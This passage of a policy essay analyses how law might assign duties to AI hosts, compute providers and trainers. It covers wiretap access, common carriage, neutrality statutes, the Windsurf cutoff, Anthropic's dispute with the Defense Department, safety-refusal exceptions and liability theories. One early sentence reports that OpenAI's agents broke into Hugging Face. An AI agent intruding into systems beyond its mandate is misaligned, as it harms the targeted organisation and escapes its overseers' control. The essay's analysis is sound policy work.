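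A version of CALEA for AI would require a host to be able to isolate one account's requests and answers, preserve them and hand them over under a court order. Hosts are well placed to do this because they already handle requests in readable form. A host with zero data retention could still comply by starting to keep records when the order arrived. A compute provider could supply billing records, but it would often have no readable requests to hand over, like a telephone company whose customer encrypts calls.

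Such a duty would help police investigate a known suspect. It would do little to discover misuse, because somebody has to be suspicious before a judge can issue an order. Lawrence recognises this and expects cooperation on AI to focus more on detecting malicious users and then blocking or monitoring them. A tap also cannot recover requests made before it began. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, no judge could have named a suspect, and OpenAI took weeks to understand what the agents had done.

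The law on child sexual abuse images offers a compromise. American online services must report such images when they learn of them, but federal law doesn't require them to search. Lawrence notes that some search voluntarily. A similar rule for AI hosts would protect privacy better than a general duty to monitor. But it would also reward hosts that chose not to look, so it would work best alongside some minimum requirement to do so.

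### Carrying a message and composing one

Telephone networks and AI models both have high fixed costs, as Lawrence notes, but a telephone network carries content, while a model produces it. When one criminal emails malicious code to another, the network delivers what the sender wrote, whereas code that a criminal requests from a model exists only because the host's servers generated it.

American communications law makes a similar distinction. Under the Telecommunications Act of 1996, telecommunications means transmitting information of the user's choosing "without change in the form or content". A company that sells this service to the public is a common carrier. An information service offers capabilities such as generating, storing, transforming or processing information, and its provider can't be classed as a common carrier.

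Lawyers have argued for two decades over whether broadband is common carriage. Yoo's *Common Carriage's Domain* describes how supporters of net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all lawful traffic equally, embraced common carriage after a court struck down the first federal rules. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had long classed broadband as an information service. It reclassified broadband as common carriage in 2015, reversed that decision in 2018 and restored it in 2024. Courts upheld the 2015 and 2018 decisions by deferring to the agency under *Chevron*.

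In *In re MCP No. 185* (2025), a three-judge Sixth Circuit panel held that broadband providers offer only an information service, because they give customers the capability to acquire, store and use data. The FCC therefore had no power to impose net neutrality on them as common carriers. With *Chevron* overruled, the judges did not have to defer to the FCC's reading of the law and decided the question themselves. State net neutrality laws remain in force, as Broadband Breakfast's *Sixth Circuit Tosses Net Neutrality* points out.

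If a company that connects people to websites offers an information service, a company whose model writes the answer surely does too, since "generating" is the first activity listed in the statutory definition of that service. The FCC could therefore hardly make OpenAI or AWS's Bedrock a common carrier under the existing Act. But the ruling interprets only that statute, and Congress could write another.

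The statute also doesn't help distinguish model hosts from compute providers. A compute provider stores and processes information, so it falls into the same statutory category as a chatbot. Who determines the content and whether the business really serves all comers are better guides to which of them more closely resembles a carrier.

| Business | Who determines the output | Does it offer the same service to anyone? | Resemblance to a carrier |
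|---|---|---|---|
| Compute provider | The customer's software | Yes for standard rentals, no for large negotiated contracts | Fairly close |
| Host running a customer's own modified model | Mostly the customer, through the weights | Often | Moderate |
| Host serving a closed model | Mostly the trainer, with the host's filters | Usually, under rules on use | Weak |
| Deployer | The model, under the deployer's instructions and tools | Depends on the product | Very weak |

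A compute provider does a little more than carry data, because its machines also change it. But the customer chooses the program that makes the change. Renting out a server is a bit like renting out a printing press and letting the customer decide what to print.

Small computing contracts resemble common carriage more than large ones do. Someone who rents a server by the hour pays a published price and accepts standard terms. Anthropic's $45 billion agreement with Nscale is an individual bargain, like the contracts that make a haulier a private carrier. Under the traditional test, providers would therefore owe a duty to serve mainly to small renters, the customers they know least about.

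Hosts such as Fireworks are hard to classify as a group. When Fireworks runs weights that Cursor trained and uploaded, it acts much like a compute provider, although it can read the requests. A host that offers models it selected itself has more responsibility for the choice. AWS both rents out bare machines and serves Claude, so a law that made all of AWS a common carrier would apply the same rules to services that need different ones.

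Someone who runs GPT-OSS at home is not carrying anything for anyone else. The nearest thing to a carrier is Hugging Face, which delivered the weights unaltered. It would be well placed to refuse files it knew to be dangerous, but like a railway that has delivered chlorine, it can't control how they are used afterward.

A company can have safety duties under any of these labels. In 2005 the FCC applied CALEA, the federal wiretap-access law, to broadband providers even though it classed broadband as an information service, because CALEA has its own, broader definition of a carrier. An appeals court upheld the decision in 2006. Broadband companies therefore have to make wiretaps possible but have no federal duty to serve everyone equally. Lawmakers could likewise require AI hosts to keep records or refuse some requests without classifying the hosts as common carriers.

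### Public utilities as a family

Sitaraman takes a broader view of the law, treating common carriage as one part of public utility regulation, which has covered electricity, banking, grain elevators and insurance as well as transport. Lawmakers decided which businesses belonged by analogy, without a checklist. Sitaraman compares the result to a family resemblance, in which relatives share many features but no single feature is essential.

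Most common carriers and similar businesses supply something people need for other activities, as a farmer needs a railway to get crops to market. They usually sell services rather than goods. Competition in their markets tends to work poorly because of natural monopoly or oligopoly, network effects, high switching costs or the need to connect with other suppliers.

Compute providers fit this description quite well. AI companies need computing for almost everything they do, buy it as a service, and find it expensive to move to another cloud. Closed models have some of the same features, since thousands of applications depend on a single model, but customers can switch models more easily than clouds. Open weights fit badly because they are more like a good than a service, since a user can copy them once and never deal with the supplier again.

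Sitaraman lists many reasons why governments regulated these businesses, including building infrastructure, preventing favouritism and extending service to everyone. He does not list preventing customers from harming outsiders. A resemblance to public utilities therefore supports a duty to serve much more than a duty to monitor or refuse.

The most detailed proposal for AI's infrastructure is Ramzanali's draft bill for cloud companies. The bill would bar cloud providers from discriminating in access, price or quality among similar customers who want "lawful and reasonable use" of their services, and require them to separate from businesses that make AI models and applications. It responds to real complaints, and Ramzanali cites a Federal Trade Commission report in which one large cloud company put a start-up behind a major AI partner in the queue for scarce chips.

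The bill adds a safety duty to this duty to serve. Cloud companies would have to verify the identities of foreign customers, under the rule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024. Ramzanali would drop that rule's requirement to report the training of large models, which critics called hard to administer and unsupported by proven risks. The two duties are compatible because a provider can serve all lawful customers and still know who they are, as banks do.

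The bill's scope would matter for safety in two ways. It exempts private clouds, so a lab that built its own data centres would escape both duties. It also sets no minimum size, because Ramzanali thinks small businesses play no meaningful part in the cloud market. But many small companies rent out a server or two, and they would struggle most with identity checks.

Nie and colleagues propose that state utility commissions oversee the cloud, starting with rules on open pricing, equal treatment and interoperability. They argue that cloud computing is uniform and easy to meter, unlike web search and social media, which adapt to each user. States' attempts to make search and social media common carriers have run into legal trouble partly because of this adaptation. The argument works well for chip time rented by the hour but less well for the cloud as a whole, since AWS listed 356 products in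 2025. It also counts against treating a chatbot as a carrier, because a chatbot tailors every answer.

Other proposals put more weight on safety. The Open Markets Institute's *Engineering the Cloud Commons* recommends a dedicated regulator that would require audits, stress tests and open access on fair terms. Saxena (2026), in *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*, reports Jayapal's plan to separate the AI infrastructure business from the AI systems business, much as the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 separated ordinary banking from investment banking. The plan would also require federal charters and safety testing. A charter is a licence to operate, so a regulator could make safety a condition of entering the market instead of deriving it from the duty to serve.

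In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) want Congress to create a new expert agency. They blame many of AI's problems on markets that Congress never regulated, including cloud computing. Their argument fits the lesson of *Riffin*, because a duty to carry dangerous cargo is reasonable only if some agency has the expertise to write the safety rules.

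### The free-speech objection

In the United States, a law regulating what AI models may output has to satisfy the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Barthold argues that most such laws would violate it.

The first is that people have a right to receive information. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans return a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Barthold argues that if citizens may read a foreign government's propaganda, they may also read a model's answers, whether or not a human wrote them. The bookseller case extends the argument to intermediaries, because a burden on the seller also limits what people can read.

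Barthold also argues that AI companies are editors because they choose the training data, decide what the model should refuse and adjust its manner. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority of the Supreme Court said that a social media company's choices about its feed are protected editorial activity, although this part of the opinion was guidance to lower courts and not strictly necessary to the ruling. Barthold rejects attempts to avoid the problem by calling digital services utilities or common carriers.

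Some judges are less sure that a language model's output is speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued over the suicide of her son, who had been talking to a chatbot. The company sought dismissal on free-speech grounds, but Judge Anne Conway refused because it had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. She drew on Justice Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody*, where Barrett raised the question of whether a human makes an expressive choice when a company leaves content decisions to a language model. The case later settled. Barthold replies that Jackson Pollock didn't know where every drop of paint would land, and nobody doubts that his paintings are protected.

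Regulators can also argue that a chatbot is a product, or that they are regulating conduct rather than speech. Barthold answers that a book is a product too, and that the government can't avoid the First Amendment by calling speech something else. He accepts rules on data practices, cybersecurity and energy use.

Barthold has the stronger argument on political opinions and ordinary advice. A law dictating what models say about an election would be dangerous whoever wrote it. The argument is much weaker against a narrow duty to refuse help with serious crimes. Courts have long allowed governments to punish speech integral to a crime, and in 1997 a federal appeals court let the relatives of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The argument is weaker still for agents, because when a model sends commands to a hospital's computers, no reader's freedom to weigh ideas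 needs protection.

A duty to serve might also force a company to produce speech it rejects, depending on what the duty covers. The law could let a host choose what its model refuses but require it to apply those refusals equally to every customer. The Supreme Court has accepted some compulsory carriage, as in 1997, when it upheld a law requiring cable companies to carry local television stations. Compute providers have an even weaker claim to be editors, since they ordinarily don't know what their customers' models produce.

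A model host can't easily claim both an editor's freedom and a telephone company's lack of responsibility for what callers say. A newspaper can reject any article for any reason, but it can be sued over what it prints.

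## When a duty to refuse meets a duty to serve

A company under a duty to serve will sometimes have good reason to turn someone away, so a law that imposes the duty has to define which refusals stay lawful. "Refusal" can mean a model or filter declining a single request, a host turning away a customer, or a contract ruling out a whole use.

### Requests, customers and uses

Refusing a request is the mildest of the three, because the customer keeps the account and can ask for something else. The trainer builds some refusals into the weights, and the host or deployer can add filters.

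A host refuses a customer by closing an account or declining to open one. A deployer can do the same to a single user, and a compute provider can do it to a host. Refusal blocks the customer's harmless uses along with any harmful ones, and may put a start-up out of business.

A trainer or host usually refuses a use by banning it in a contract or usage policy, but the ban may depend entirely on the customer's cooperation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes Claude Gov, models that Anthropic made for national security agencies. Anthropic's contract terms banned two military uses, but the company couldn't see the Defense Department's prompts and had no technical way to enforce the ban.

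How much a duty to serve restricts these refusals depends on whether it requires equal treatment or service for every lawful purpose.

| Refusal | Under a neutrality rule | Under a duty to serve every lawful use |
|---|---|---|
| Of a request | Lawful if the host refuses the same request from all similar customers | Lawful only if the request is unlawful |
| Of a customer | Lawful only for a good reason, such as fraud | Lawful only if the customer breaks the law |
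| Of a use | Lawful if similar customers get the same terms | Unlawful unless the use itself breaks the law |

Neither kind of duty matters much for local use, which involves no host.

### The model statute

Ramzanali and Rajan drafted a model statute for their neutrality rule. Its central clause forbids "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" among similarly situated customers, in wording based on the Communications Act of 1934. The clause covers prices, access, speed, reliability and which model versions a customer may use. The provider's own products count as customers, so a regulator could compare Anthropic's treatment of a rival coding tool with its treatment of Claude Code.

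Other clauses would bar a provider from favouring its affiliates when computing is scarce, charging customers for switching to another model, or using confidential information from a customer's app to compete with that customer. The provider would have to publish its prices and its policies on denying service, but it could still charge more for faster service.

Under the statute's exceptions, a provider would not have to serve a company that a foreign adversary controls, or one on a federal list of sanctions targets or security risks. It also would not have to obstruct compliance with a law or court order.

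The exception for misuse has a drafting error. Under its literal wording, nothing in the statute requires a provider to "protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity". This frees providers from a duty the statute never imposed, but doesn't permit them to refuse anyone. Ramzanali and Rajan clearly meant to permit refusal, because their main text calls for exceptions for misuse and for the AI efforts of adversarial nations. A court might decide that refusing a fraudster is not "unreasonable" anyway, but a host should not have to rely on that during an attack. Congress could fix the clause by stating that nothing in the statute prohibits a provider from protecting against such activity.

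The statute also applies widely, because it sets no minimum size or market share. Anyone who offers a model to customers in other states would have to comply, including AWS, Fireworks and a start-up with ten customers. A compute provider that only rents out chips would not have to comply.

### A narrower rule with a numerical test

In February 2026, Besanson and Marcelo Celani proposed neutrality duties for gatekeepers only. A company would qualify if many products depended on its model and switching them to another would be costly, if close substitutes had lagged behind for some time, and if the company competed with its own customers. It would then have to give outsiders' products the same quality of service as its own and offer similar buyers non-discriminatory terms. It would also have to record which tools its models select for a task and whether commercial deals influenced the selection.

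An auditor would test the quality of service by sending repeated requests while holding the region, price tier and type of request constant, which requires neither users' data nor the model's weights. Besanson and Celani suggest investigating any gap of more than 15 per cent in the slowest response times or in denial rates that lasts for seven days, unless the company has documented objective criteria that explain it. Suppose the slowest 5 per cent of requests take at least 4 seconds through a lab's own coding tool and at least 4.8 seconds through a rival's. If that 20 per cent gap lasted for seven days, the lab would have to explain it.

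The denials in this test are mainly quota denials, in which a host turns away a request because the customer has reached a limit. The test would be harder to apply to safety refusals because they are rare. If a filter blocks 100 of 100,000 requests from one tool and 120 of 100,000 from another, the 20 per cent gap could easily be due to chance. With ten times as many requests, the same gap would be unlikely to arise by chance.

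Customers also send different kinds of requests. A tool for security engineers will send far more attack code than a tool for web designers, so even a fair filter will block more of its requests. An auditor can control for this by sending the same test requests through both accounts. If the host refuses more of them from one account, it is treating the customers differently. If it refuses the same ones from both, the filter is probably reacting to the content.

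### Windsurf

By April 2025 Windsurf had annual recurring revenue of $100 million, and OpenAI was negotiating to buy it for $3 billion. Less than a month after the press reported a deal, Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude. An Anthropic spokesperson gave the reason as "prioritizing capacity for sustainable partnerships". Kaplan made his remark about not selling Claude to OpenAI two days after the notice. According to Ramzanali and Rajan, some frustrated users left for Windsurf's competitors. OpenAI never completed the purchase. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and other leaders in a $2.4 billion deal, and Cognition bought the rest of the company.

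Anthropic had a reasonable case. Businesses don't normally have to supply their main competitor, and OpenAI might have learned a lot about Claude from a company that had built its product around it. Windsurf could reply that it was still independent, hadn't broken any rules and couldn't rebuild its product in five days. Anthropic also sold a competing tool, Claude Code, so it stood to gain from Windsurf's difficulties.

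Under the model statute, Windsurf would probably win, since none of the exceptions fits. Anthropic could argue that a start-up about to join OpenAI is not "similarly situated" to other coding tools, a phrase the statute doesn't define. But if a court agreed, a lab could drop any customer that talked to a rival, which would defeat the purpose of the rule. Anthropic could rely on scarce capacity only if it showed that it had cut off other customers by the same criterion.

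The result under Besanson and Celani's proposal is less certain. A regulator would first have to show that Anthropic was a gatekeeper, and by late 2025 Windsurf offered more than 20 models from several companies. The audit would also have come too late, because it measures service over seven days and Windsurf had less than five days' notice.

A required notice period would have helped Windsurf more than an audit would have. The law could require, say, 90 days' notice when a host drops a customer for commercial reasons and none when it does so for safety. Anthropic would then have had to keep serving Windsurf for three months or produce evidence of a danger.

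A second dispute involved a customer's customer. In January 2026, the press reported that Anthropic had curtailed xAI's use of Claude through Cursor. xAI is Elon Musk's AI company. The model statute probably covers this too, because it forbids unreasonable preferences among "persons" as well as customers. But a host needs the power to block a customer's customer so that it can stop one dangerous user without cutting off a whole application. A neutrality rule should therefore let hosts keep this power but restrict the reasons for using it.

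### Anthropic and the Defense Department

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Department were looser than its commercial terms. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department demanded that the terms permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two bans.

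The dates below come from the court order and from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 January | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept, and threatens to label it a supply-chain risk or compel its services under the Defense Production Act |
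| 26 February | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refuses |
| 27 February | President Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth tells military contractors to stop all business with the company |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes |
| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin, in California, issues a preliminary injunction against the president's order, Hegseth's order and one of the designations |
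| 8 April | The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, declines to suspend the other designation |
| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 25 September | The D.C. Circuit upholds the other designation by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case |

The Department argued that elected governments and the law should set limits on the military, and that a supplier with its own limits would have a "veto power" over operations. An official also said that, at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic had proposed that the Department call the company in real time to ask for an exception. The Department can't fully inspect a language model, so it has to place some trust in the company that trained it.

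Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that Congress had written surveillance law before AI changed what surveillance can do. The company repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

Both arguments have merit, and the two sides could have respected both by ending the contract. Lin's injunction applied to the penalties the government had added, especially the orders to other agencies and to contractors whose work had nothing to do with the military. It did not require the Department to use Claude or prevent it from changing suppliers.

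The Department also feared that Anthropic would replace its contractual ban with a refusal built into the model. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the D.C. Circuit majority that the Department "reasonably feared" such a change to Claude's design (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Lin found much less basis for the fear. According to evidence the government did not rebut, Anthropic can't alter or shut down a model once the Department has deployed it, and the Department and its cloud suppliers test each new version before use. This is a good answer to the fear of a sudden shutdown in wartime, but a weaker one to the fear of a subtle change in the next version, because no test covers every request.

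The courts applied different statutes, which partly explains their different results. The statute before Lin concerns an "adversary" who might "subvert" a system. The statute before the D.C. Circuit lists similar acts but ends with "otherwise manipulate". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority read "manipulate" neutrally, so a company can be a risk because of what it does, whatever its motive. CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in the case.

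Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deceptive acts by "nefarious actors". Henderson warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a restriction the Department considers unreasonable. The ruling therefore makes it dangerous for a military supplier to refuse a use openly in a contract, even though customers can plan around that kind of refusal most easily.

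For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work. The D.C. Circuit did not overturn Lin's separate ruling that the wider penalties were illegal. As of 20 November, the full D.C. Circuit had not decided whether to rehear the case, although Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely.

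A neutrality rule would hardly have affected this dispute. It binds sellers, so it would not have stopped the government from blacklisting one, and Anthropic had given the Department more freedom than it gave its commercial customers. A private security company that wanted the same permission for offensive operations might have a better complaint, but Anthropic could answer that a company and an army are not similarly situated.

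A duty to serve every lawful use, by contrast, would have decided the dispute in the Department's favour. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* supports such a duty partly to keep private suppliers from overruling governments. But a government has great influence over what counts as lawful, especially in secret military and intelligence work. A supplier's refusal is a weak check on that power, since the government can usually buy from someone else, but the duty would remove that check entirely.

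### Three hard examples

A graduate student might ask how to make an animal virus spread more easily. The request may be lawful and the student sincere, so an exception for crime, fraud or malice would not cover it. A neutrality rule would let the host refuse without an exception, as long as it refused everyone, but a duty to serve every lawful use would require it to answer.

The neutrality rule becomes harder to apply when the host wants to answer a verified laboratory but not the student. In a similar case in 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to make the model usable for the agency's work. A good rule would permit such special access, as long as any customer who passed the same checks could have it.

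A second example is a customer whom the host suspects of planning an attack but can't prove guilty. Let *p* be the probability that the customer is malicious, *H* the harm that suspension would prevent if so, and *L* the loss to the customer if innocent. Suspension does less expected damage than continued service when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*L*, or equivalently *p* > *L* ÷ (*H* + *L*).

If suspension would cost an innocent customer $200,000 and prevent a $10 million attack, the host should act once the probability of guilt passes about 2 per cent. If the attack would do only $200,000 of damage, the host should wait until guilt is more likely than innocence. Suspension is less useful when an attacker can move to another host. If the attacker would succeed in moving half the time, *H* falls to $5 million and the threshold rises to about 4 per cent.

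A law that always required proof on the balance of probabilities would therefore be much too strict for the worst harms. But 49 out of 50 customers at the 2 per cent threshold are innocent, and they need some protection. The law could let a host suspend service immediately, but require an employee to review the evidence within a few days and restore the account if the suspicion proves weak. The host could also start with a milder step, such as disconnecting an agent's tools.

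In the third example, a refusal also harms a rival. Suppose a lab finds that several users of a competing coding tool are preparing break-ins, and it cuts the tool off. The lab may have acted for safety, for profit or for both.

Courts can infer different motives from the same facts. In the majority opinion, which Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces at length, Katsas concluded that the Department acted because of the contract, since it had tolerated Anthropic's public advocacy for years and acted only when contract talks failed. Lin concluded that Anthropic's speech was a substantial part of the reason, since the Department had also tolerated the contractual restrictions for two years and acted the day after Amodei's public refusal.

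Comparisons would be more reliable than trying to determine the lab's true motive. A regulator could ask whether the lab had cut off other customers on similar evidence, whether it applied the same filters to its own coding tool, and whether it could have blocked only the few dangerous users. If the lab had asked the rival to close those accounts and the rival had refused, cutting off the rival's whole tool would be much easier to defend.

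### Three ways to write the exception

A safety exception could let hosts refuse for any safety reason that a regulator can review afterwards, only for reasons on a published list, or only when an official orders it.

| Example | Published list | Reviewable reasons | Official order only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous biology request | The host refuses if the list covers it | The host refuses and keeps a record of why | The host answers until an agency forbids it |
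| Suspected attacker | The host suspends the account if the evidence meets the published standard | The host suspends the account at once and justifies it later | The host keeps serving until an agency names the customer |
| Refusal that harms a rival | The rival can object that its conduct is not on the list | The regulator compares the rival with other customers | The host can't cut off the rival, or any attackers among its users, by itself |

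Ramzanali and Rajan's transparency clause already requires a basic published list. A list tells customers what may be refused before they build a product, and it is easy to enforce. However, a precise list helps attackers stay just outside it, and a vague one, with entries such as "harmful activity", permits almost any refusal. Any list will also miss dangers that nobody has thought of yet. A sensible compromise is to publish the categories of refusal and how to appeal, but keep the exact filter settings secret.

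Besanson and Celani's proposal is closer to reviewable reasons because it lets a company justify a gap with documented criteria. It also adds quick dispute resolution and temporary remedies. A regulator can examine evidence that would be unsafe for the host to publish. But the design needs expert staff, and it works badly if the regulator takes months while a start-up loses customers.

Letting a host refuse service only on an official order removes its discretion, much as regulators decide which dangerous cargo a railway must accept. This rule protects rivals best, but it gives the least protection to people whom an AI-assisted attack might harm, because no agency can review suspicious accounts every hour. It also fails when the government is the customer. In the dispute over Claude, Anthropic would have needed a government order to refuse a use that the government was demanding.

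Official lists can be wrong too. One exception in the model statute lets a provider refuse any company that the federal government has listed as a national security risk. Lin found that the government had given Anthropic that kind of label to punish it for its speech. A host that relied on such a list might cut off a blameless customer without examining any evidence.

Reviewable reasons are the best of the three options for most refusals, supplemented by published categories. Official orders are still useful when an agency knows something the host does not, such as the identity of a foreign intelligence front company.

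### Whether the exceptions would swallow the rule

Critics of a neutrality rule can object that any company wanting to hurt a rival will claim to be acting for safety. Besanson and Celani themselves observe that outsiders can't easily see how a host treats each customer, and that hosts can plausibly attribute differences to capacity, safety or the prevention of abuse. Narrowing the safety exception would make it harder to use as a pretext, but it would force hosts to serve people they have good reason to fear.

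But a law can attach conditions to refusals that are hard to meet dishonestly. It could require the host to write down its evidence when it refuses, because reasons that appear later deserve less trust. In the California case, the government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum that it wrote after two of the three actions it was defending. The law could also require the host to apply the same standard to its own products and to refuse no more than the danger requires.

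It could then shift the burden of proof to the host. If a rival showed that a refusal had given the host a commercial advantage, the host would have to prove that it would also have refused a customer that was not a competitor. Lin used a similar test for retaliation, under which it was not enough for the government to show that it *could* have acted for a legitimate reason.

These conditions would not catch every pretext, particularly when a host refuses only once and documents its reason carefully. If a start-up is wrongly refused, a regulator can restore its access and order compensation, though this may come too late to save the business. But nobody can undo an epidemic, so it is better to let a host refuse first and penalise it later if its reason was false.

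The penalty has to be large enough to make pretexts unprofitable. In the earlier example, a company gained a net $10 million by slowing its rivals. If a regulator caught one such pretext in four, the penalty would have to exceed $40 million. Besanson and Celani would tie penalties to a company's revenue from inference, so a large lab's penalty would easily reach that level. One per cent of Anthropic's total revenue for the first half of 2026 would be about $163 million.

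## How to divide the duties among trainers, deployers and compute providers

Rules about refusal assume that somebody already has a duty to refuse. Legal scholars have three well-known theories of who should have a duty when several companies could have prevented the same harm. They developed these theories for accidents, corporate fraud and nuclear power, and none fits the whole AI supply chain.

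### Three ways to assign a duty

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, the "least-cost avoider". Suppose a trainer can correct a fault in a model for $5 million, while each host would have to spend $100,000 to filter out its effects. Filtering would cost 200 hosts $20 million in total, so the trainer should pay to correct the fault, but if there were only ten hosts, they should pay for filtering because it would cost just $1 million.

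The least-cost avoider is often hard to agree on. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, give the example of a user who relies on false medical advice from a model. The trainer could have made the model more cautious, the deployer could have added a warning, and the user could have checked the advice.

The theory's main weakness is that it picks one party, when two precautions may work best together. Suppose a fault would cause $100 million of harm. The trainer can prevent 60 per cent of it for $5 million, and the hosts can run a filter that prevents half of the rest for $8 million. The trainer is the better choice if only one party acts, but the hosts' filter would still prevent another $20 million of harm. A trainer that had to pay for all the harm could in principle pay the hosts to run the filter. Anthropic could arrange this with AWS, but the trainer of an open model doesn't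 know who all its hosts are.

Gatekeeper liability makes a third party police somebody else's conduct. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, defined it as liability for private parties who could disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation, as an accountant can by refusing to approve false accounts. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes Kraakman's four conditions for imposing it:

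1. Practicable penalties can't deter serious misconduct.
2. Gatekeepers don't have enough private incentive to stop it.
3. Gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, whatever alternatives the wrongdoers have.
4. Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect it at reasonable cost.

A host of a closed frontier model meets these conditions fairly well, because an attacker who needs that model can't get it elsewhere. A host of an open model fails the third condition, since the attacker can download the weights. Compute providers mostly fail the fourth, because they can't read requests.

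Kraakman also distinguished between bouncers, who turn away bad customers, whistleblowers, who alert the authorities, and chaperones, who know their clients well enough to influence them. A compute provider can be a bouncer for its largest customers, and a host can be both a bouncer and a whistleblower. Only the deployer usually sees enough of a task to be a chaperone.

The main weakness of gatekeeper liability is that the gatekeeper's interests can conflict with its duty. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) notes that gatekeepers may try harder to escape liability than to prevent wrongdoing, and that they depend on money from the clients they have to watch. A host that charges by the token earns more from an agent that makes thousands of break-in attempts than from one that makes ten.

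Channelled liability puts all responsibility on one actor. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Exposé des Motifs of the Paris Convention* (2020) explains that the operator of a nuclear plant is strictly and exclusively liable for accidents, so victims don't have to prove carelessness or work out which supplier made the faulty part. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences explains that under the American version, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, a supplier may be liable in principle but the operator pays. In return, operators get capped damages and guaranteed insurance. Faure and Vanden Borre report that the scheme had grown to $10.76 billion in 2005.

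Channelling liability to the operator makes compensation simple but weakens everyone else's incentive to prevent accidents. *Channelling of Nuclear Third Party Liability towards the Operator* asks whether nuclear architects and engineers should be liable too. The World Nuclear Association's *Liability for Nuclear Damage* defends channelling on the assumption that the operator, unlike someone buying a car, spends four or five years helping to build the plant. This reasoning fits OpenAI, which trains and runs ChatGPT, but not a hospital that buys access to Claude and had no part in its training.

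Channelling liability to one party also can't help a victim who doesn't know whom to sue. A town beside a damaged reactor knows which reactor it was, but a hospital that has been hacked may not know that the attacker used an AI model, let alone whose model it was.

### Who should do what in the four cases

The table below applies the theories to the four cases. It is original analysis, and no existing law or published proposal divides the duties exactly this way.

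| Duty | Own service | Cloud resale | Open-weight hosting | Local use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the model | Lab and outside auditor (disputed) | Lab and outside auditor (disputed) | Original trainer before release, then the modifier (disputed) | Original trainer before release (disputed) |
| Monitor use | Lab | Cloud company (disputed) | Deployer within a task, host across customers | Nobody (disputed) |
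| Refuse requests | Lab | Lab through the weights, cloud company through filters | Host for a short list, deployer for the rest (disputed) | Original trainer, through refusals that users can remove |
| Verify customers | Lab, for risky access only (disputed) | Cloud company, for risky access only (disputed) | Compute provider checks large hosts, host checks deployers, deployer checks users who want risky access (disputed) | Nobody (disputed) |
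| Report incidents | Lab | Cloud company, to the lab and the regulator (disputed) | Deployer or host, whichever finds the incident | Original trainer, if it learns of one |

**Evaluation.** For closed models, the dispute is about how far to trust the lab. A coalition told the Senate that audits must be mandatory and independent, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google would have audit firms begin by checking whether a company followed its own process, while Anthropic has suggested assigning assessors at random. Random assignment is the better idea, because an auditor chosen by the lab has the same financial dependence that Tuch describes. The lab should still run its own tests, since it has the best access to the model.

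Trainers of open models can't foresee every modification, but they can foresee that somebody will remove the refusals, so they can test a version without them. If that version could give serious help with a biological weapon, the trainer should keep the weights private. Applying the same rule to lesser dangers would take useful models away from defenders such as Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 during an attack. Anyone who modifies a model should test what they have changed.

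**Monitoring.** Giving cloud companies the duty to monitor use of the models they resell would not expose customers' data to anyone new, because these companies already handle the customers' requests. A lab could argue that it should do the monitoring itself, because it knows the model best and can compare activity across several clouds. However, some customers choose a cloud company precisely to keep their data from the lab.

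For local use, regulators could turn to software developers. Zittrain predicted this in 2006, when file-sharing networks had begun to work without a central website that a court could shut down. Regulators might ask developers to write programs that somebody could recall or alter after installation. The equivalent today would be a version of llama.cpp that reported dangerous requests. But the program's code is public, so a criminal could delete the reporting feature, and only honest users would remain under surveillance.

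**Refusal.** A host of open models can say that it lacks the context to judge a request, and a deployer can say that it lacks the money to build filters. The duty to refuse can be divided using Curl and Rozenshtein's distinction between harms that depend on context and those that don't. Child sexual abuse images are harmful whoever asks for them, so the host can refuse them for every customer. Whether to answer a question about a network's weak points depends on who owns the network, which the deployer is more likely to know.

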